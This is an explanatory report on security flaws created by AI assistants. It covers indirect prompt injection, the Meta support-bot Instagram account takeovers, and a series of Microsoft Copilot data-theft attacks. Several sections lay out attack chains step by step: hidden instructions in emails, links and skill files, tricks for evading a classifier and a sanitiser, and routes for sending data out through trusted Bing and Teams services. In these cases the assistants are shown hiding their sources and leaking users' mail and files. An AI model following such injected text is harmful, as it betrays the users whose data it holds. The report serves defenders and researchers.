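# Security Flaws Introduced by AI Features in Consumer and Security Software

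## How an AI feature can be turned against its user

An AI assistant is a product feature built on a large language model, a program trained on text that produces its output from everything placed in its input. Over the past few years, software companies have added assistants to browsers, mail programs, phones, banking apps, customer support and security tools. Many of these assistants are also agents, which can use tools to open pages, send mail or run programs. These features have given attackers a new way to gain access. An attacker who cannot log in to a victim's mailbox can still send the victim a message, and if the victim's assistant treats a sentence in that message as an instruction, it carries out that instruction with the victim's access.

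Such an attack does not need a programming error in the usual sense. The assistant is designed to follow instructions written in plain language, and those instructions may come from an attacker instead of the user.

### What goes into the model

When a person types a request, the software around the model builds a much longer input. It starts with the developer's instructions, which describe the product and its tools and are normally hidden from the user. The user's request comes next, followed by whatever the software has fetched to answer it, such as a web page or a dozen emails. The software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model continues the sequence one token at a time. If the continuation contains a request for a tool, such as a mailbox search, the software runs the search and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues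 from there. An agent may repeat this loop many times for one request, and each round can add text written by someone new.

Developers label the parts of the input and train models to give the developers' instructions more weight than a sentence in a fetched page. But the labels are also tokens, and the software doesn't enforce the extra weight, which is only a learned tendency. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens", after which the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Even a model that usually ranks them correctly may fail on a particular phrasing, and an attacker can keep trying different ones.

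### Indirect prompt injection, and why it is not SQL injection

Security researchers use the term untrusted content for anything the model reads that an outsider could have written, such as a web page, an email, a calendar invitation or the note on a bank payment. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted content, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In the older, direct form, the user is the attacker and types something meant to make a chatbot break its rules. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the indirect form makes the user the victim. One poisoned page can reach everyone whose assistant retrieves it. The instructions can work even when people can't see them, as with white letters on a white background or text concealed in an image or a sound recording.

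Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A vulnerable website pastes what a visitor types into a search box directly into a query, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they give the database a command with blanks in it and supply the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks. The database never interprets those values as commands.

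David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without a surname, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. In one example, a recruiter uses an AI tool to score CVs, and an applicant adds a hidden line telling the tool to approve the application. The developer cannot ensure that the tool treats the CV only as data, because a language model has no separate mechanisms for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can filter out suspicious text, mark the data or train the model to prefer real instructions. David C sees these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. This argument is based on how current models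 work and does not prove that future models will have the same flaw, but companies that sell assistants describe the problem in much the same way. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

Brodt and colleagues instead object that the analogy understates the damage. SQL injection is mostly confined to the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application's permissions and tools can reach. In some products, this includes remote code execution, where the attacker runs a program on the victim's computer. Both objections seem right, but David C's is more basic, because the reach of the attack would hardly matter if there were a dependable fix.

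An older term for a program in this position is "confused deputy", meaning a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. For example, the caretaker of a block of flats has keys to every door. A stranger leaves the caretaker a note, signed with a tenant's name, asking for a plumber to be let into flat 12 at noon. The caretaker opens the door, and the "plumber" steals the television. The lock worked and the caretaker was entitled to use the key, but the tenant had not made the request.

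An ordinary program can check which account a request came from. A language model has no equivalent check, because it receives the user's instructions and an attacker's text in the same stream. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to assume that an attacker will sometimes steer the model, to use ordinary code to limit what it can then do, and to keep language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

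### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through a confused assistant if it has three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Moving private data out to the attacker is called exfiltration, and a web address is enough to do it. Any program that requests an address from a server sends the server the whole address, including any words or numbers someone has added to the end.

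In an invented example, Anna is selling her flat and has emailed her solicitor the lowest price she would accept. Her mail program has an assistant that can search her mailbox and show pictures in its answers. A would-be buyer wants to know that lowest price.

1. The buyer emails Anna a polite question about the boiler. Under the signature, in white type on white, sits a paragraph of instructions for any AI that handles the message.
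2. Next morning Anna asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. The software fetches the new messages, the buyer's among them, and joins them to her request.
3. The model follows the white paragraph as though it were part of the job. It calls the mailbox search, which Anna has allowed it to use, and finds the letter to the solicitor.
4. The model writes the summary and adds a picture to it. The picture's web address belongs to a server that the buyer runs, and the address ends with Anna's price.
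5. Anna's mail program tries to show the picture and so requests the address. The buyer reads the price in the server's log.

Anna sees a sensible summary, perhaps with an empty square at the bottom. She never clicked on anything the buyer sent, so this is a zero-click attack, although it did depend on her using the assistant normally.

If the assistant is given the unread messages but cannot search the rest of the mailbox, the model still follows the instructions in the white paragraph, but step 3 fails because the private data, the solicitor's letter, is out of reach. If the assistant instead handles only messages that Anna wrote herself, there is no untrusted content, and the attack fails at step 2 because the buyer's paragraph never enters the input. If the assistant still has both the private data and the untrusted content, but the mail program blocks pictures from outside addresses,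 the attack stops at step 5. The price then appears only on Anna's own screen, provided that the assistant has no other way to send it.

The first two remedies would make a mail assistant almost useless, because people want it to search their mail, and other people wrote most of that mail. Vendors have therefore tended to block the routes by which data can leave. Willison, who has collected dozens of these attacks, reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually in this way. Blocking every route is difficult because there are so many. A tool that can load an image, call an outside service or merely show a link for the user to click can send data out. Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from several makers, and then no single vendor can separate its parts.

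### Four kinds of harm

Blocking the way data gets out keeps Anna's price from being stolen, but the buyer's paragraph still controls the model and can cause other kinds of harm.

An attacker can make an assistant take an unauthorised action without getting any data back. If the assistant can delete files, make payments or change account settings, hostile text is enough to trigger those actions. The takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant were attacks of this kind.

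An attacker can deceive users through an AI assistant even if it has no dangerous tools. The assistant only has to pass on the attacker's message, such as a false security warning with a phone number to call. People who would delete this warning if it came from a stranger may well believe it when it appears in their bank's app.

An AI feature can also fail to detect a threat. Companies now use models to screen mail, advertisements and suspicious files, and text inside an item can lead the model to pass it. No data leaves the computer at that moment, and the user notices nothing because the only sign is a missing warning.

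Attempts at all four have turned up on live websites. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden instructions meant to extract sensitive information, start payments, make AI tools recommend a phishing site that imitated a betting platform, and get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer.

### What criminals have done so far

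There is little public evidence that these attacks succeed. Unit 42 believes the scam advertisement, which sold "military glasses" at a fake discount, is the first reported case of hidden instructions built to defeat an AI advertisement checker, and presents its findings as proof that criminals now use the technique in attacks. It also writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a checker in actual use. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason to give the lack of confirmed successes at least as much weight as the claim about criminal use.

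In April 2026, Google researchers ran a more systematic search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They searched for familiar injection phrases, had a model sort the hits, and checked the results by hand. Most were pranks, attempts to get better placement in AI answers, and notices telling AI crawlers to go away. A few pages contained crude attempts to steal data or wipe the reader's computer, but the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google's post does not give the underlying counts. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint also reported finding live payloads on public sites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

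By July, criminals were selling tools on closed forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Proofpoint, an email security company, describes these tools in *Notes from Underground*. It had not yet seen the hidden-text technique used regularly or at scale, and doubted whether one of the advertised PDF tricks would work at all. It speculates that criminals have little reason to change methods because deceiving people still pays well enough.

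So far, researchers have carried out much more advanced attacks than thieves are known to have. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, from first entry to final damage, and found that many of the 36 studies and incidents they reviewed went through four or more (at least 21 according to the abstract, at least 15 according to the introduction). But their sample mixes laboratory demonstrations with real incidents, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do. The count of real victims is low, but it may miss some, because Google's scan covered only public web pages, without most social media or any private mail, and a victim in Anna's position would have nothing to report.

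In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's account, which lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the steps in the attack, along with fake job interviews and malicious downloads. The tool's importance is disputed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal calls the hijacked tool the only new element in an otherwise classical attack. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead emphasizes the help that AI gives attackers.

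### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and publish after the fix. Many flaws then receive an identifier in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that helps people make sure they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2025-32711 refers to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The identifier contains a year and a serial number, and does not indicate how serious the flaw is.

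The CVSS score (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker can attack over the internet, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much secrecy or control the victim could lose, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. Vendors and news reports normally quote the base score, which measures how bad the flaw is, not how likely anyone is to use it. Two assessors can score the same flaw differently. A missing CVE number means little for AI assistants, because many of them run on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor can repair a flaw without asking customers to install anything, and vendors often give such repairs no number.

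## Meta's support assistant and the hijacked Instagram accounts

In March 2026, Meta promised Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that would "help resolve account problems for you from start to finish". *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) said that the assistant typically responds in under five seconds and can act on some requests itself, including password resets. Signed-in users would get these actions on Facebook first and on Instagram later. Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Its *Customer support* page advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions", including secure password resets and help regaining an account.

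The March announcement also mentions protection against account takeovers, but by separate AI systems that enforce Meta's rules. In early tests, one of these systems stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A human reviewer might have thought each of these harmless on its own.

Meta introduced the assistant because users who lost access to their accounts had long had no human support, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*. By the end of May, attackers were using it to hijack other people's accounts.

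### How the takeovers worked

Pro-Iranian hackers posted a video of the method on the messaging service Telegram, and Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described what it showed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, quotes a news report with a few more details. Together they give this order of events:

1. The attacker chose an account and connected through a VPN, a service that makes an internet connection appear to come from somewhere else. The connection seemed to come from near the owner's home, which was meant to avoid setting off Instagram's automatic protections.
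2. The attacker started a password reset for the account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which the attacker controlled.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address. The attacker typed the code into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appeared.
5. The attacker set a new password and logged in. The owner's password no longer worked.

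The code in step 4 proves only that the person in the chat can read mail sent to the new address. A stranger who supplied that address can do so too, so the code doesn't verify identity, although it looks like it does. It would have shown that the person had any right to the Instagram account only if it had gone to an address the owner had registered earlier.

Meta's version is slightly different. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the tool High Touch Support and describes it as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram. When someone gave an email address that had never belonged to the account, the system sent a password reset link there "rather than rejecting the request". The letter does not mention a code or the linking of a new address. In both versions, the system did not compare the address in the request with the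 one on file.

### Was the model at fault?

Meta wrote in the letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path" for the missing comparison. If Meta is right, the fault was an ordinary programming error that a web form without AI could also have had.

The evidence mostly supports Meta on this narrow point. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the attacks, shows a short, polite request that a real customer with a new email address might have typed. The attackers did not need repeated pressure or clever phrasing, and the message contained little that would have led a better-trained model to refuse it.

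Still, "functioned as intended" is an odd defence, because Meta intended the tool to let someone who had not logged in name an account and start a password reset for it. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters, "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls." Willison (2026) concluded that nobody should connect a support bot to a process that lets it hand over an account in one go. Meta chose to make that connection, and it should have tested what happened when a stranger asked for somebody else's account.

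Schneier wrote that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but that there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class". He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. He seems right about the models but too pessimistic about password resets, because ordinary code can compare two email addresses, and the wording of the chat won't affect the result.

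His objection is harder to answer when a customer really has lost access to the old mailbox. A strict comparison would lock that customer out, so the company has to accept some other proof of ownership. If a model judges that proof, an attacker can try to persuade it. The blog Cybersecguru, which Krebs on Security quotes, believed that Meta had given the assistant this kind of work, including relinking lost addresses and verifying ownership. Meta does not say in its letter whether the model ever judged who owned an account.

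Human staff can be fooled too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are just as eager to help as people and just as easy to trick. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, by contrast, assumes that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. Even if some agents would have failed to do so, an attacker would have had to find one and talk to them each time. With the assistant, anyone who had seen the video could repeat the same request at any hour.

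### Why this was not indirect prompt injection

Experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack "prompt injection", but Willison wrote that it hardly qualifies. It was not indirect prompt injection, because the attacker typed directly into the chat and the victim did not have to use the assistant.

The attackers only asked for a service that Meta had advertised, so this was not a typical direct injection either. The assistant was still a confused deputy, because it used its authority on behalf of people who had no right to it.

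The label matters when choosing a defence. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would have found none in these chats, because the wording was harmless. The problem was who was typing, which a model cannot identify from the text.

### A check that the model cannot skip

Suppose that Maya runs a bakery and registered its Instagram account with her work email. A stranger tells the assistant that the account is theirs and asks for a reset link at a different address. The model believes the stranger. But it cannot send the link itself. It can only call a function that Meta's programmers have written, which might look like this:

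```
send_reset_link(account, address):
    if address is not in confirmed_addresses(account):
        refuse
    otherwise:
        send the link to address
```

The stranger's address is not on Maya's list, so the function rejects it. How convincing the stranger was makes no difference, because the function does not take the conversation as input.

The list must contain only addresses that Maya confirmed before the chat began. If the assistant could add an address on request, the stranger could add their own and then pass the check, so adding an address needs its own protection, such as a code sent to the old address. In a simpler design, the model passes on only the account name, and the function sends the link to the address Maya registered. The stranger can then do no more than trigger an unwanted email to her.

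As a general rule, software may use a model to interpret a request, but must not use it to decide whether the person is authorised to have what they ask for. Meta's planned repair follows this rule. The company told Nebraska that, before relaunching the tool, it would make the recovery system verify email addresses against existing account information before starting any reset.

### How many accounts, and whose

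In the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. According to the Nebraska letter, Meta counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls this figure an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, instead wrote that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, which makes the figure sound like a minimum.

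A few days later, The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) reported a larger number, based on internal Meta documents. According to Android Authority's summary, *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), attackers compromised roughly 20,000 of these accounts, and in thousands of other cases the username was changed or the owner temporarily lost control. Some of the difference could be accounts where an attacker reset the password and then failed to get past two-factor authentication, but that would not explain the changed usernames.

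The known victims include the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, whose account briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The Obama White House's dormant account displayed similar images. Meta confirmed the hack of that account but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web. However, the internal documents seen by the Times apparently list it among the affected accounts, along with the account of the home security company SimpliSafe, according to GigaLaw's summary, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*.

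Other attackers wanted the usernames themselves. Collectors pay large sums for short names from Instagram's early days, and the hackers behind the video said they had taken several that would resell for more than $500,000 in total. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, also lost control of her accounts. She told Reuters that she got back in within five to ten minutes, but other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

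Anyone who got in could have read private messages and seen the owner's date of birth and contact details. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on June 12, adds that linked Facebook and Threads accounts may have been exposed.

### How long the abuse lasted

Meta's notice to users gives the period as April 17 to May 31, 2026, just over six weeks, and the Maine listing has the same start and discovery dates. The Decoder, a German technology news site, rounds the period up to "nearly seven weeks", while Whittaker calls the abuse "months-long". Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reports that the flaw had existed for several months, citing Telegram messages that 404 Media had reviewed. According to GigaLaw's summary of the Times account, a group of hackers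 discovered the bug in March.

These dates may refer to different events. Hackers could have found the flaw in March and kept it to themselves, and the first takeover Meta later identified could have happened on April 17. Instructions then spread on Telegram on May 31, the day Meta says it discovered the problem. The official notices are evidence of six weeks of abuse, but they omit when the bug first appeared and how Meta ruled out earlier cases.

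### Did two-factor authentication help?

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* states that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely. Tangermann writes that changing the email address let them complete two-factor authentication. Fast Company Middle East quotes a user who claimed to have lost several "locked down" accounts.

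In its breach letter, however, Meta says that after resetting the password, the intruder could log in only if the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video also said that their method had failed against every account with this protection. They had no obvious reason to make their own attack sound weaker, so their statement is better evidence than Meta's word alone. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of two-factor authentication that Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

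Part of the confusion may come from treating the password reset and the login as one event. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* notes that hackers could request a password reset even for an account protected by two-factor authentication. The owner might find that their password no longer worked and reasonably think someone had broken in, although the attacker had not passed the two-factor step. The code the assistant sent to the attacker's mailbox also looks much like a two-factor code, which could explain why some reports said the attackers had completed that step.

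However, the figure of 20,225 does not show whether any accounts with two-factor authentication were hijacked, because Meta counted only accounts without it.

### The fix and what came after

On Monday, June 1, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the issue "has already been fixed". The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that on Tuesday more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked.

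Meta's letters suggest that when the flaw was first described as fixed, the tool had been switched off but not repaired. The company told Nebraska that it had disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the abuse. But on June 5 it still said it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool. Only the June 12 notice to users says that Meta had fixed the bug.

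If the tool was off, something else must explain Tuesday's reports. Sellers of stolen usernames have a reason to claim that their method still works, and they could have been selling names taken earlier. Meta was also requiring affected users to complete a security check and a new password reset, which would have temporarily locked out some rightful owners. The takeovers may have continued, but these claims are weak evidence that they did.

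Meta kept using AI for support. According to internal documents quoted by the Times, it agreed "to leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". It also told the attorneys general that it was reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. Reuters reported that Meta's shares fell more than 5% after the news, at a time when investors were already worried about its AI spending.

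In March 2024, well before the Instagram attacks, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that Meta act immediately on a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about account takeovers (Dissent, 2024, *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*). A lawsuit over hacked Facebook accounts was also under way before the attacks. A federal judge dismissed its claims in January 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, but let them try again (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit*). By July the judge had indicated that claims over Meta's failure to help users recover hacked accounts were likely to proceed (Xu, 2026, *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*). The case does not concern the assistant, but a ruling on what Meta owes people who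 lose their accounts could also matter to the Instagram victims.

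## Microsoft Copilot and the leaking of private mail and files

Only an organisation's own staff can open Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sells to organisations. Outsiders can't type requests to it the way the people who took over Instagram accounts did with Meta's assistant. But Copilot reads mail from anyone, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers repeatedly used an email or a doctored link to extract private data through it. Software usually sent the data out by automatically requesting a web address that contained it.

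Several Microsoft products share the Copilot name, and a fix to one does not always reach the others. Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, calendar, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. It has its own search page, Enterprise Search. Copilot Personal is the consumer version. Copilot Cowork, a newer product, is an agent that performs longer tasks using the employee's permissions.

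### EchoLeak: an email that waits for a question

In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes each step.

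When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches the employee's mail and files for passages on that subject and adds the best matches to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The matches can include an email from a stranger, which has no effect until Copilot retrieves it.

The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask, so Aim wrote one very long email that repeated the same instructions under many headings, each on an office topic such as training new staff or taking leave. Retrieval software often splits a long text into pieces and matches each one separately, which would give the email many chances to match a question. Ravia did not know whether Copilot's retrieval worked this way, but in Aim's tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

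Suppose Priya, who works in personnel, asks how much sick leave a colleague is owed after an operation. The software fetches the leave policy, a manager's email that mentions the colleague's diagnosis, and the attacker's section on leave. That section contains an instruction to put the most sensitive item available into a web address, and the model writes an address that ends with the diagnosis.

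The attack could reach only what was in the model's input at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any mail and files Copilot had fetched, rather than the whole mailbox. What the attacker got therefore depended on what the user had asked Copilot.

### Four defences and how they failed

Microsoft had a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions and stop them before they reached Copilot. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia says this was easy, partly because developers have few realistic examples for training such a classifier.

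Microsoft's software also removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes in Markdown, which uses punctuation to mark formatting. A Markdown link can give the address right after the link text or further down, like a footnote. The software removed only the first kind. It also missed images written the second way, which were more useful to the attacker because an image loads without a click.

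The browser still blocked requests to the attacker's server because Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load pictures. The list included many Microsoft sites, so Aim looked for one that would pass a request along. A SharePoint function did this, but only after the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams function did it without an invitation. The browser requested the picture from Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the diagnosis.

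Copilot normally cites the emails it uses. In the malicious email, the attacker told the supposed recipient never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that the victim would have mistaken the result for a broken link or image.

The link remover and the list of permitted sites are ordinary code, so a programmer can fix the gaps in them. The classifier's task is harder because a genuine email may also ask a colleague to gather project files.

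Ravia sees the core of the problem as what Aim calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. They admit that this would make Copilot less useful, and it would lose much of its value for anyone whose job is dealing with customers. They also write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but their own table of defences marks this one as failing to stop zero-click theft. The table is theoretical, since they ran no experiments.

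Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip footnote-style links and embedded pictures from incoming external mail, as well as reported options to restrict Copilot's use of that mail.

They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. This is an overstatement, since Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take only very limited data.

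### Reprompt: a link that fills in the question

*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal that used a link instead of an email. Many AI products let a link contain a question, which the page fills in and submits when it opens. An attacker could replace the question with instructions. The victim had to click once on a link to a real Microsoft address, and Copilot then followed the instructions as though the victim had typed them.

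Copilot can fetch web pages, so the attacker needed no picture. The attacker instructed it to fetch an address on the attacker's server with the victim's details added. Varonis got past two safeguards. Copilot usually would not fetch an address without a reason, so Varonis presented the task as a puzzle. Copilot could also remove sensitive data from the address, but it did so only for the first request. When Varonis told it to do everything twice, Copilot deleted a test phrase from the first address and sent it intact in the second. Varonis guesses that Microsoft had limited the check to save time.

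The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions. In the published example, it requested in turn the user's local time, location, other known details and a summary of the last conversation. An attacker could choose each question based on the previous answer, and nobody could tell from the original link what the server would request. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab.

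The Next Web dates Varonis' report to August 2025, and TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates the fix to January 2026. Varonis told business customers that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. That was true of the complete attack, but its first step turned out to work there too.

### SearchLeak: a new way to reach old web flaws

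In June 2026 Varonis also published *SearchLeak*, about Enterprise Search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack again began with one click on a Microsoft link that carried instructions in place of a search query. The researchers were surprised that this worked because they had expected the business product to have stronger protection.

The instructions told Copilot to search the victim's mail, take the title of a message and put it in the address of a picture. To prevent this kind of leak, Microsoft's software wrapped each completed answer so that the browser would display any picture code as plain text. But the page showed the answer while the model was still writing it, so the browser requested the picture as soon as its code appeared, before the software had wrapped the answer. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes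 first.

The content security policy still blocked the attacker's server, but this time the attack got around it through a Bing feature that finds pictures similar to one on the web. The user supplies the picture's address, and Bing's own servers fetch it. Copilot's page allowed pictures from Bing, so the browser sent Bing a request containing the attacker's address, and Bing requested that address, sending the stolen title with it. Getting a trusted server to make a request of the attacker's choosing is called server-side request forgery, and security researchers have known about it for well over a decade.

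Neither old flaw would have been much use on its own. An attacker could not put a picture into a page that only the victim could see until Copilot made this possible by writing one on request. The attack needed all three parts, so fixing any one of them would have broken this chain.

A stolen message title can expose a login code, since services often put these codes in the title, and the example Varonis gives is a security code. Varonis adds that an attacker could have reached whatever the victim could open, including calendar entries, salary lists and acquisition plans. This is plausible given the victim's permissions, but Varonis's step-by-step demonstration steals only a title.

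Microsoft assigned the flaw its number, CVE-2026-42824, on June 4, according to The Next Web, and had patched it by the time Varonis published on June 15.

### What the repairs left open

A year before SearchLeak, Aim's EchoLeak report listed the permitted image sites, including Bing. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but another site on the list could still pass requests to outsiders. Varonis now advises companies to review every permitted site that fetches web addresses on a user's behalf. The list's owner has to repeat this tedious review whenever one of those sites gains a feature.

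The Reprompt fix also left Copilot open to attack. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published in August, describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal. It reports that a link containing a question only filled in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. But a second, undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run the question immediately. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why automatic running was impossible.

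CoSnitch sent data out the same way as Reprompt, in the address of a page that Copilot fetched, but it could reach more data because users can connect Copilot Personal to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Varonis says it reported CoSnitch in December 2025 and that Microsoft shipped the patches on August 18, 2026. Microsoft therefore already had a report of a closely related attack when it fixed Reprompt in January 2026, and took about eight months to patch CoSnitch.

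Aim's researchers, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, also returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new zero-click attacks on it. As with EchoLeak, an unread email took effect when the user made an ordinary request. The data could leave through a picture's address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain a program's actions) that blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the three routes on September 17, November 11 and November 15.

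Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the picture route went through Bing. It may have used a different Bing feature from SearchLeak, but Bing apparently remained a way to get data out for at least three months after the June repair. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the sequence of patches supports it, since Microsoft closed the routes that researchers showed it while outside text could still steer the model towards the next one.

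### Copilot Cowork and the message to oneself

Copilot Cowork can write and send messages, which gives an attacker more ways to misuse it. According to Microsoft's documentation, it would ask permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison publicised in May 2026, found that Cowork sent messages to its own user without asking, and that the user had no setting to change this.

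The exception looks harmless, because nobody else receives the message. But opening a message in Teams or Outlook also loads any outside pictures in it. PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, built its attack on this:

1. The user downloads a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, and adds it to Cowork. Someone has hidden hostile instructions in it.
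2. The user asks Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork opens the skill.
3. Cowork collects download links for the user's recent files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.
4. Cowork puts the links into picture addresses in a Teams message to the user.
5. The user opens the message, Teams requests the pictures, and the attacker receives the links.

A web address can hold a title or a password but hardly a financial report. The attacker gets around that limit by sending download links, and can then collect whole files.

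The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, using a skill with five malicious lines out of 81. Five trials are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but they show that the attack was repeatable. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two Anthropic models that Cowork had been choosing between. Opus searched for the week's documents more thoroughly and so leaked more of them.

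An approval button might not have helped much. PromptArmor found that Cowork's record of its actions never displayed the hostile part of the message, even when the user clicked on it. A user who saw only "send weekly summary to yourself" would probably have approved it. Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule, when nobody is present to approve them.

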